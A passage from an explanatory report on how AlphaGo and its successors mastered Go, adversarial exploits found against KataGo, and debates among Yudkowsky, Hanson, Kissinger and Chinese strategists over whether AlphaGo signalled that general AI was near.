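| Good | 1965 | Harder than chess; the program would need formal principles or the ability to learn | Go fell 19 years after chess, to a program that learned |
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Fotland | 1997 | Brute force worthless; a program must play like a person | AlphaGo combined search with learned judgement |
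| Hsu | 2007 | Possible within 10 years, by brute force | 9 years, by a different method |
| Coulom | 2014 | Perhaps 10 years | Less than 2 years |

Hsu came closest to the date, but he expected the improvement to come mostly from faster searching, whereas AlphaGo relied on learning from millions of human moves and from games against itself. Fotland was right that a program needed something like judgement, but wrong if he meant that it had to get that judgement the way people do. Good gave no date, so he avoided the others' error, and his two options hold up well.

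Hut based his estimate on how badly the programs of 1997 played. Their play reflected the methods programmers had then, and it couldn't show how long they would take to find a better one. McDermott had made a similar mistake about chess when he told his students, after Kasparov's win in 1996, that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. It took one year. Simon made the opposite error, predicting ten years for something that took forty, so experts aren't always too cautious about machines.

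When Johnson asked Hut about AlphaGo's victory, Hut replied that he had been "way off". In a piece that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Johnson recalled writing in an earlier article that a win at Go would show that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing, and said that this no longer seemed so true. He had named the task in advance, as Dennett wanted skeptics to do, so he couldn't pretend that he had never expected anything of Go, but that hadn't made Go a good test.

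## How did AlphaGo win, and how general was it?

AlphaGo had the same two parts as Deep Blue, a tree search and an evaluation function. But nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go, so DeepMind trained one program to judge positions and another to suggest which moves the search should look at.

The size of Go also made the search harder. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts a typical Go game at 150 single moves, compared with 80 in chess, which gives Go about 10^360 possible sequences of moves. Alpha-beta pruning would cut that number enormously, but it works by comparing scores, so without a good evaluation function a deeper search would only have compared more unreliable scores.

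### Judging a position by playing it out

Go programmers had already found a way around this problem in Coulom's combination of tree search and random games, which they call Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer and colleagues, who helped to write the Go program Fuego, describe four steps that the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves already in the tree until you reach its edge.
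2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path through the tree, and forget the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

Suppose the random games that follow move A end in a win 73 percent of the time, and those that follow move B only 54 percent. The program then ranks A higher, although it contains no rule that explains why A is better. A high percentage can come from luck, so programs also take into account how many games were played after each move. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

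In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a 9 by 9 board. It had little built-in knowledge of Go beyond the rules. This wasn't enough on the full board. Random games are a poor way to judge a position that depends on one exact reply. If a large group of stones survives only when its owner answers at a single point, random players will usually miss that point, and the results will count a safe group as lost.

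### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree and the win records and added two neural networks. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, which training changes a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo's networks received the board as a 19 by 19 image, much as similar networks receive photographs. The policy network estimated how likely a strong player would be to choose each legal move. The value network gave the whole position a single number, an estimate of who would win.

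At each position on its way down the tree, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through the move so far, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of visits to all the moves in that position together, and n is the number of visits to this one. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors moves that it has not examined much. Here are two moves after 100 visits in total, with c = 1:

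| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.40 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.049 | 0.569 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 × 10 ÷ 11 = 0.091 | 0.591 |

Move A has the better results and the policy network likes it more, but the search goes to B next because it has hardly looked at B. If both averages stay the same, the search visits B four times and then returns to A. (The other 10 visits went to moves that score lower. AlphaGo itself set c to 5 and measured results from −1 to +1.)

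Chess programmers had given up this kind of selective search, but AlphaGo's rule never permanently discards a move. An unvisited move with a probability of only 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.1 after 100 visits to other moves and 1.0 after 10,000, which is enough to make the search try it.

When the search added a new position to the tree, the policy network supplied probabilities for the legal moves there. The value network estimated the winner, and a much simpler program played one quick game from that position to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move on the path. When its search time was up, it played the move it had visited most.

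### Where the networks got their judgement

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. It predicted the player's move correctly in 57 percent of positions it had not seen, compared with 44 percent for the best result from any other research group. The simpler program for quick games was right only 24 percent of the time, but it picked a move in 2 millionths of a second, while the policy network took 3 thousandths.

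A copy of the policy network then trained by self-play, playing about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in a single day. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The trained copy beat the original more than 80 percent of the time. Without searching ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. Pattern recognition alone, the ability that Hearst had stressed in chess, was therefore enough to make a program a good amateur at Go, but the network recognized only Go patterns.

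The value network needed far more games than people had recorded. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorized how those games had ended, and its average error was 0.37 on new positions against 0.19 on the ones it had trained on. DeepMind then had the self-play network play 30 million more games and trained the value network on one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions. A single estimate by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

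AlphaGo's search unexpectedly worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrated on the single best one.

They also tested AlphaGo with parts missing. On their rating scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games:

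| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick games | 2,177 |
| With simple patterns in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest other program | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

Each part made AlphaGo considerably stronger, but it was still stronger than Crazy Stone with any one of them removed, so no single part explains the win.

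Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo's networks learned from games purely by general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation function was handcrafted. That is true of how the networks learned, but people chose the networks' inputs. These included the number of empty points next to each group of stones, and whether a common kind of chase across the board would end in a capture. A network given only the stones and the recent moves predicted human moves almost as well as one given the full set of inputs, but won only 30 percent of its games against it.

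### The matches

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four extra stones, it still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi. A larger version, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, beat the single-machine version in 77 percent of their games.

In October 2015, the larger version played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. It won the formal match 5–0. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, of which Fan won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, but the combined score of 8–2 gives a better idea of the difference between them.

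The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks, and its value network was trained on games AlphaGo played using search. Professional commentators first thought the match's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a mistake, according to Hassabis, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. He presents the move as proof that AlphaGo could go beyond imitating people. AlphaGo could do this because its selection formula lets the search keep returning to a move that the policy network rates as unlikely for a human player, provided that the results are good.

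A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. The same year AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, according to a course timeline from the University of Alberta.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues call this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". McCarthy, who criticized brute force in chess, would presumably have approved. But the comparison counts only positions examined during the match. AlphaGo had already trained on tens of millions of games, far more than any person learning Go could play.

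### Learning without human games

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and received only the stones on the board as input. It used a single network to estimate both the move probabilities and the winner, and it did not play quick games to the end.

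AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network does alone. So the program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and recorded the probabilities the search gave to the possible moves and who won. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better training examples. A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best one.

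At the start, the moves were random and the search provided no useful training signal. The only real information was who had won, which the rules determine however badly both sides play.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match, using 4 of Google's specialized chips to its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. These scores support Google DeepMind's (2017) description of its own program as "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

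To see what the human games had contributed, the researchers trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert moves. It improved faster at first and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer some that nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are long chases across the board, late in its training, though they are among the first things a beginner learns.

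AlphaGo is mixed evidence for the insight claim. Its combination of learned evaluations of moves and positions with a small search looks more like human play than Deep Blue's method did. But the strongest version was worse at predicting human moves than a weaker one, and its builders suggested that its strategy might be different in kind from human play.

### From one game to several

Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero that they would have to replace for another game. It consisted of the rules, a scoring method, a network structure that fitted the 19 by 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. The list is short, but it doesn't show whether the method would work elsewhere.

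*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that one algorithm, AlphaZero, started from random play and the rules and reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours. It beat a world-champion program in each game. According to this preprint, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in the published version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, that the strongest chess programs relied on evaluation functions that experts had refined by hand over decades.

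AlphaZero no longer used the symmetry of the Go board, which chess lacks, but according to Plaat it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go. He finds it surprising that one design could play chess, shogi and Go. Until then, programmers had built each strong program around a single game, and he credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to know which position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (preprint 2019, published 2020) describes MuZero, which learned a substitute for them. MuZero turned the board or video game screen into an internal summary, and learned to predict how each move would change that summary, what to play, and how well the game would go. Its search used these predictions. MuZero matched the earlier programs' superhuman play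 at chess, shogi and Go, and outperformed earlier systems overall on Atari 2600 video games.

### A general method and narrow systems

Each of these steps made the method more general:

| Program | Human games used in training | Rules inside the search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaZero | None | Supplied | Chess, shogi, Go |
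| MuZero | None | Learned | Chess, shogi, Go, Atari games |

The trained systems were narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game, so the AlphaZero that played chess could not play shogi. Training for each new game started again from random moves. The original AlphaGo was narrower still. In Go, White gets extra points for moving second, and AlphaGo's value network was trained with that number fixed at 7.5. DeepMind therefore kept the 7.5 points even in games where the opponent got extra stones, which departed from the usual handicap rules.

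AlphaZero looks much more general than Deep Blue if we judge the learning method rather than the trained program. There is some case for doing so, since a newborn baby can't play chess either. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2014 that programs given the rules of an unfamiliar game failed to learn useful knowledge about it, and that nearly all of them fell back on random playouts. AlphaZero learned such knowledge for three games. But engineers had to describe each game to it in a suitable format, and it couldn't read the rules, ask questions or notice that a pin in chess is something like a trap in another game. A person taking up a new game can already do these things.

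The method also worked only where three conditions held. The goal had to be fixed, as it was in AlphaGo's training, which counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1 regardless of the margin. The result had to be clear, as it is in Go or an Atari game but often isn't in a conversation. And the program had to be able to play an enormous number of games. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. That speed was possible because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little computation. MuZero did not use the rules in its search, but it still learned from games in which a simulator or an emulator (a program that imitates the Atari console) applied them.

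These conditions limit the claim about the method but don't refute it, since some scientific and mathematical problems can also be given a fixed goal and a clear score.

### What superhuman Go programs still get wrong

AlphaGo's successors are far stronger than any person, but they can also lose in ways that a beginner would not. Most of the evidence comes from KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's response to any position, but had no access to its internal workings. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

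The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under a formal scoring rule. It worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and a simple fix stopped it. The second was much more serious. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on an expensive home computer. Fifty games is a small sample, but even a much lower win rate would be remarkable.

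The adversary is a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats everyone else, but it loses to most amateurs.

The adversary won by exploiting one weakness in KataGo, which is bad at telling whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones are in danger. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group.

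One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, even beating it after giving it nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, though the evidence is less clear. The adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people who understood the adversary's strategy used it to beat both, and several others. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate project in which an adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero 65 percent of the time when the copy used a modest amount of search.

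KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from dangerous positions of this kind, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against the improved program using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested the defences more thoroughly. They examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more of these positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. In each case a newly trained adversary found a way through:

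| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from dangerous positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training from dangerous positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The December 2023 version lost by making a different kind of mistake, giving away stones for nothing. Most of the other losses again involved ring-shaped groups. The researchers also trained a program with a different type of neural network from KataGo's to professional level, and it had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always plays against a copy of itself may never meet the positions that would correct its mistakes.

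The defences helped somewhat. The nine-round version lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against, and searching more made it harder to beat. But it had learned to handle particular cases without learning the general idea. To a human player, the new versions of the trick differ only slightly from the old one and are no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which that feature decides the game.

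This is good evidence that KataGo does not understand the safety of stones the way people do, since a person who understands why a group is in danger can usually recognize the same danger in a slightly different shape. It is weaker evidence that KataGo understands nothing about Go. People have blind spots too, and nobody can look for them by playing millions of games against a champion who doesn't learn between games. But a person who lost this way twice would work out what had happened and stop falling for it, perhaps after one conversation with a friend, whereas KataGo needed a new round of training and then lost to a variation.

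None of this shows that Go required general intelligence, because that claim was about beating the best humans, and AlphaGo did that in ordinary matches against opponents who were trying their hardest. But these weaknesses do make "mastery" harder to define. If mastering Go means never making a losing mistake that an amateur would easily avoid, KataGo has not mastered it. Tseng and colleagues think a program that met this standard would probably need significant changes to its design, but they do not suggest that it would need general intelligence.

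## Was AlphaGo a sign that general AI was near?

AlphaGo could only play Go, so people who saw its victory as a sign of general AI had to base that view on something other than its range of abilities. Some pointed to how it had learned and how quickly it had improved. Others worried about what governments and armies might do with machines like it.

### Why Yudkowsky raised the alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People sometimes asked him what would suggest that little time remained before general AI. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's victory or robotic cars.

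Yudkowsky was impressed by how AlphaGo had got its skill, though he did not claim that Go requires general intelligence. People learn Go largely by intuition, which he credited to the brain's way of learning, one that works well on many different things. Neural networks now seemed able to acquire something like that intuition. DeepMind had also shown that a single network design could learn to play many old computer games. He thought researchers might be getting close to learning methods that generalize as the brain does.

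He treated AlphaGo as evidence about how hard it is to build general AI, and did not conclude that deep learning itself would produce it. Suppose nobody knows whether general intelligence depends on five big ideas or five hundred. If a few general-purpose ideas and a lot of computing power achieve something a decade ahead of the trend, five becomes more likely. How much more likely depends on how much Go has in common with everything else that minds do, and he said little about that in the post.

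Yudkowsky also said that a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs could be the next sign. He meant that machines would do things people had considered impossibly difficult for AI, not that they would program as well as humans. Naming this sign made his interpretation of AlphaGo easier to check than most.

He was also quick to draw conclusions from the games. After AlphaGo's second win against Lee Sedol, he wrote that its games looked even to human players although it won in the end. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. In a note added to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he conceded that this loss had at least partly invalidated the post, and that it might take several years to find out what truly superhuman Go looks like.

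### The argument with Hanson

Yudkowsky made a more detailed argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". They were debating how suddenly general AI would arrive, not how soon, but both questions depend on whether general intelligence comes from a few powerful methods or from many separate pieces.

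In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had doubted the importance of what he called architecture, the basic design of a system. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge of each subject, and on special-purpose components that many companies would build and sell to each other. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this in three ways:

- It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better as a result.
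- A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors, and did not need parts from a large market of suppliers.
- Computer Go went from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to programs far beyond any human in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He argued that Hanson expected slow, piecemeal progress even for machines with the extra ability that makes people general. Progress should then look at least as slow and piecemeal for machines without that ability, but in Go it did not. Yudkowsky admitted that the speed had surprised him too, and that he had lost money betting against it.

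The argument is weakest in assuming that a narrow system should be no easier to build than a general one. One subject might have a simple solution even if a thousand subjects together do not. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is also a closed world where a program can practice against itself, but he replied that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same conditions. If Hanson's side now relied on the real world being much harder to learn than Go, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because being wrong would have such serious consequences.

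Hanson answered that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Some were superhuman, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, but none had brought general AI close. He praised AlphaGo Zero's developers for adding another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed or near the last. In ordinary software, he wrote, programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complications is the main difficulty. After the earlier AlphaGo results, he had argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that innovation usually comes in many small steps and that big ones are rare.

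He also thought people were looking at the wrong evidence. To find out whether a broad and capable system has to be complex, he would look at existing ones, such as the human brain. Progress in AI had been slow when averaged over all the things people do, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

Both men could explain AlphaGo Zero, so it could not settle their disagreement. A reader who leaned toward Hanson suggested evidence that might, such as a confident scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero could be one entry in that record.

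### Kissinger and the power of a game-playing machine

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, opened his 2018 *Atlantic* essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, with a conference session on AI that he had attended three years earlier. A speaker there described a program that was learning Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the champions. Kissinger was amazed, and wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas when they met a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

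Kissinger expected AI to win any game that people gave it, but he did not think the machines were thinking. He called what they do unprecedented memorization and computation. His prediction was about AI's power, and he did not claim that the program had general intelligence or even a mind.

Part of Kissinger's argument doesn't fit AlphaGo, the example that prompted it. He wrote that ordinary automation pursues goals that people set, while AI "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo found its own moves, but its builders chose its goal. Kissinger himself wrote later in the essay that AI's only purpose in Go is to win.

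He also asked where AI would be in five years, given that AlphaZero had taken hours to reach a level of chess that took people 1,500 years. But diplomacy and government have no exact rules or clear winners, so AlphaZero's speed at chess is weak evidence of how quickly a machine could learn them.

His concern about explanation has more to do with the match. He feared that AI would reach its goals without being able to explain why its choices were right. Even professionals had at first misjudged AlphaGo's most famous move. A society that depended on unexplained advice in medicine or war would have a real problem, whether or not the AI was generally intelligent.

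### Was it China's Sputnik moment?

Chinese officers and officials also took an interest in AlphaGo, though the story has become simpler and more dramatic in the retelling.

Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reported that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol led the Chinese People's Liberation Army to hold high-level seminars and symposiums. A Chinese military journal carried a summary of one workshop in April 2016, only weeks after the match, under a title that linked the match to the use of AI in military command. Chinese strategists saw AlphaGo as evidence that a machine could do the complex analysis that commanders do. Kania described AlphaGo as narrow AI but expected its techniques to spread to other problems.

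Her longer study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), draws on Chinese-language sources and is more cautious. She warned that the army's leaders did not necessarily agree with each other and that the army seemed to have no formal strategy for AI. Its thinking also drew a good deal on close study of American military programs. She saw some perhaps irrational enthusiasm about AI, but also Chinese writers who cautioned that it was not "all powerful". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, predicted that AI would lead to "a profound military revolution". The remarks Kania quotes are about AI in general and do not mention Go, though he is often associated with this episode.

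One Chinese commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield. But a program can learn Go by playing against itself. To train algorithms for war, the army would need data about its own and its opponents' forces, and Kania pointed out that it might struggle even to collect this data.

There is less evidence for the claim that the match changed national policy. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Quartz, two professors who had advised the government on AI told The New York Times, which did not name them, that the defeats at Go had played a role in these ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) traces the phrase "Sputnik moment" to two professors who had consulted on the plan. They compared the match with the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and said officials immediately reconsidered their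 AI strategy.

Later writers dropped the professors and kept the phrase:

| Account | Which match | What the writer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers to the government, 2017 | AlphaGo's wins generally | The defeats influenced the State Council's plan |
| Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor, in a book excerpt published by TVO | Ke Jie, 2017 | AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik moment" in the eyes of Beijing's technology district |
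| Council on Foreign Relations | Lee Sedol, 2016 | The match was a Sputnik moment for China and taught it that it was behind the West |

Lee was describing the mood among technology companies, which he could observe firsthand. His account may well be accurate, but it is not evidence about what ministers decided.

Ding calls it a myth that Chinese planning for AI began with the 2017 document. The government launched its "Internet Plus" initiative in 2015, and by May 2016 it had issued a three-year plan for AI under that name. A plan for robotics appeared in April 2016, a month after the match. Officials had probably started work on both plans before AlphaGo played Lee. Kania notes that the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu was already calling for a national "China Brain" project in 2015.

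AlphaGo probably sped up a policy that was already under way and gave the policy's supporters a good story. Any such effect came from how people reacted to the match, and doesn't show that the program was powerful or that general AI was close.

### What DeepMind's later systems took from AlphaGo

DeepMind had a practical reason to think AlphaGo mattered beyond Go. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that reaching championship level was almost an aside. He hoped the approach needed for Go would also work on other problems, and he started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team returned from Seoul. The systems built in the ten years since provide a way to test this claim about the method.

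In his anniversary essay, Hassabis linked a long list of systems to AlphaGo. He used the word "approach" loosely, however, and the systems share quite different things with it:

| System | Task | What it shares with AlphaGo, by Hassabis's account |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Proving formal mathematical statements | AlphaZero's learning and search methods, combined with a language model |
| Gemini Deep Think | Hard problems in mathematics and science | An "inspired" approach, with no details |
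| AlphaEvolve | Finding better computer algorithms | A search through many possibilities, in this case computer code |
| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | A neural network that narrows down a huge number of possibilities |
| AI co-scientist | Proposing and debating hypotheses | General principles of search and reasoning |

AlphaProof has the strongest claim to be a descendant of AlphaGo. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so AlphaProof can learn whether its proof is correct, much as a Go program learns whether it won. The one major addition is a language model, which AlphaGo did not have.

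The link to AlphaFold is looser, although AlphaFold is the most important of these systems and brought Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape. Hassabis puts the number of possible shapes for an average protein at about 10^300, far too many to try one by one (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories, and then predicted structures for 200 million proteins.

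This resembles AlphaGo's early training on human games. Protein folding has no opponent, and Hassabis describes no self-play in AlphaFold. Deep learning carried over from AlphaGo, as did the idea that a network can learn where to look. The team probably also gained experience and confidence, but a research group can gain those from any success.

AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks use constantly. Hassabis compared its search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for a move. The comparison is fair, but programmers searched through large sets of possibilities long before AlphaGo. The co-scientist's connection to AlphaGo is even vaguer. Hassabis also lists projects on the genome, fusion energy and weather without identifying anything in them that came from AlphaGo, so by his account they have little in common with it beyond the company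 that made them.

All of these descriptions come from Hassabis, who heads the company that built the systems and has good reason to present them as one family. His rules for choosing problems are more informative. He looks for a vast set of possible answers, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator to learn from. Go, protein folding and formal mathematics have all three, but most of what people do at work does not, at least not in an obvious form. The method spread to problems that resemble Go in these respects, and it produced systems that Hassabis calls highly specialized.

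### Where the general systems came from

Large language models such as Gemini now come closest to general intelligence, but they are based mainly on a different technology from AlphaGo. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026) identifies it as the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google Brain published in June 2017. Google Brain was a separate laboratory from DeepMind until Google merged the two in 2023, so Gemini's link to AlphaGo is partly organizational.

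Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text that people have written. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to rewards, comes later. At Stanford, Hassabis described a stage in which human testers approve or reject a model's answers. He thinks this ties the model's words to the real world, because the testers live in it. AlphaGo was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its rewards came from the results of games rather than from people's judgments.

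Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. He had not expected a program to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or simulation. DeepMind was founded on nearly the opposite assumption. It began with Atari games and moved on to Go because games gave a program a safe world to act in and a score to improve.

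In his conversation with Manyika, he said that foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as Gemini, would undoubtedly form the backbone of any future general AI. This is a concession from someone whose company made its name with self-play. He left open whether making the models bigger would be enough, and said he would not be surprised if it also took a few more breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

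He still expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be one of the critical ingredients of general AI, alongside Gemini's model of the world and specialized tools such as AlphaFold. He writes in his essay that the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but doesn't say which or how much they contribute. They plausibly contribute a lot, since a program that can check its answers in mathematics or programming can practice as AlphaGo did. But by his account, these techniques were added to systems that got most of their breadth from text.

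### Was the sign right?

Whether general AI was near in 2016 depends on when it arrives, and people still disagree about what would count. According to Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis said that today's systems are not yet close to it. He said they lack real creativity, do not keep learning, and can solve Olympiad problems but fail at elementary mathematics when a question is rephrased. He proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, and said that today's systems clearly could not. Yet at Stanford he said general AI was only a few years away.

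If Hassabis is right, general AI will arrive well under twenty years after AlphaGo, which is soon compared with Hanson's "centuries". Hassabis has a commercial interest in his forecast, but the abilities of language models have made a wait of centuries much harder to defend than it was in 2017.

The next sign Yudkowsky suggested has also appeared. AlphaEvolve writes programs that improve on known algorithms, which most people in 2016 would have considered impossibly difficult for a machine.

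Some of his reasons for alarm have held up better than others. The argument in his January 2016 post has held up best. He took AlphaGo as evidence that neural networks and plentiful computing power could go much further than people thought, and language models later gave much stronger evidence of the same thing. He did not claim that Go-playing methods would grow into general AI, so AlphaGo could be a good sign of what was coming without having caused it. He later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system's design can be and still generalize. That is roughly the kind of evidence Hanson's sympathizer had asked for.

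The 2017 argument held up less well on the value of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did not need that knowledge, but language models became broad by absorbing as much of it as their builders could collect. Here Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge looks better than Yudkowsky's remark that our accumulated skills are "crap". However, Hanson did not expect a few laboratories to absorb that knowledge with a fairly simple design.

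Hanson was also right that general AI would need more tools after AlphaGo Zero. Hassabis's plan for general AI combines several tools, including some that DeepMind built for a single purpose. The plan is far simpler than the tangle of components Hanson had in mind, but it doesn't rely on one learning method for everything.

Yudkowsky changed his view as well. He came to think that AI might reach interesting levels of ability, even somewhat beyond human ones, just by getting bigger, without the explosive self-improvement that had been central to his case. It then seemed more plausible to him that such systems could exist for some time before anything superintelligent appeared.

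So in 2016 a careful observer could reasonably have concluded from AlphaGo that learning machines would improve faster than most experts expected. But the match gave no reason to expect that training on internet text would make them more general than playing games would. Even Hassabis, who knew AlphaGo as well as anyone, was surprised that text did more.

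## How well do today's general AI systems play chess and Go?

Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, champions that could do nothing else, large language models can do many things and were not designed for board games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI claims leading results in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and using ordinary computer programs. In one demonstration, the model fills in a Form 1040, the main American income tax return, which is close to the test Paul Saffo proposed in 1996.

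Hassabis doesn't consider today's general AI systems generally intelligent, but they can do a far wider range of tasks than any game program. How well they play chess therefore gives some idea of how much skill at a game comes with that breadth.

### How a language model makes a move

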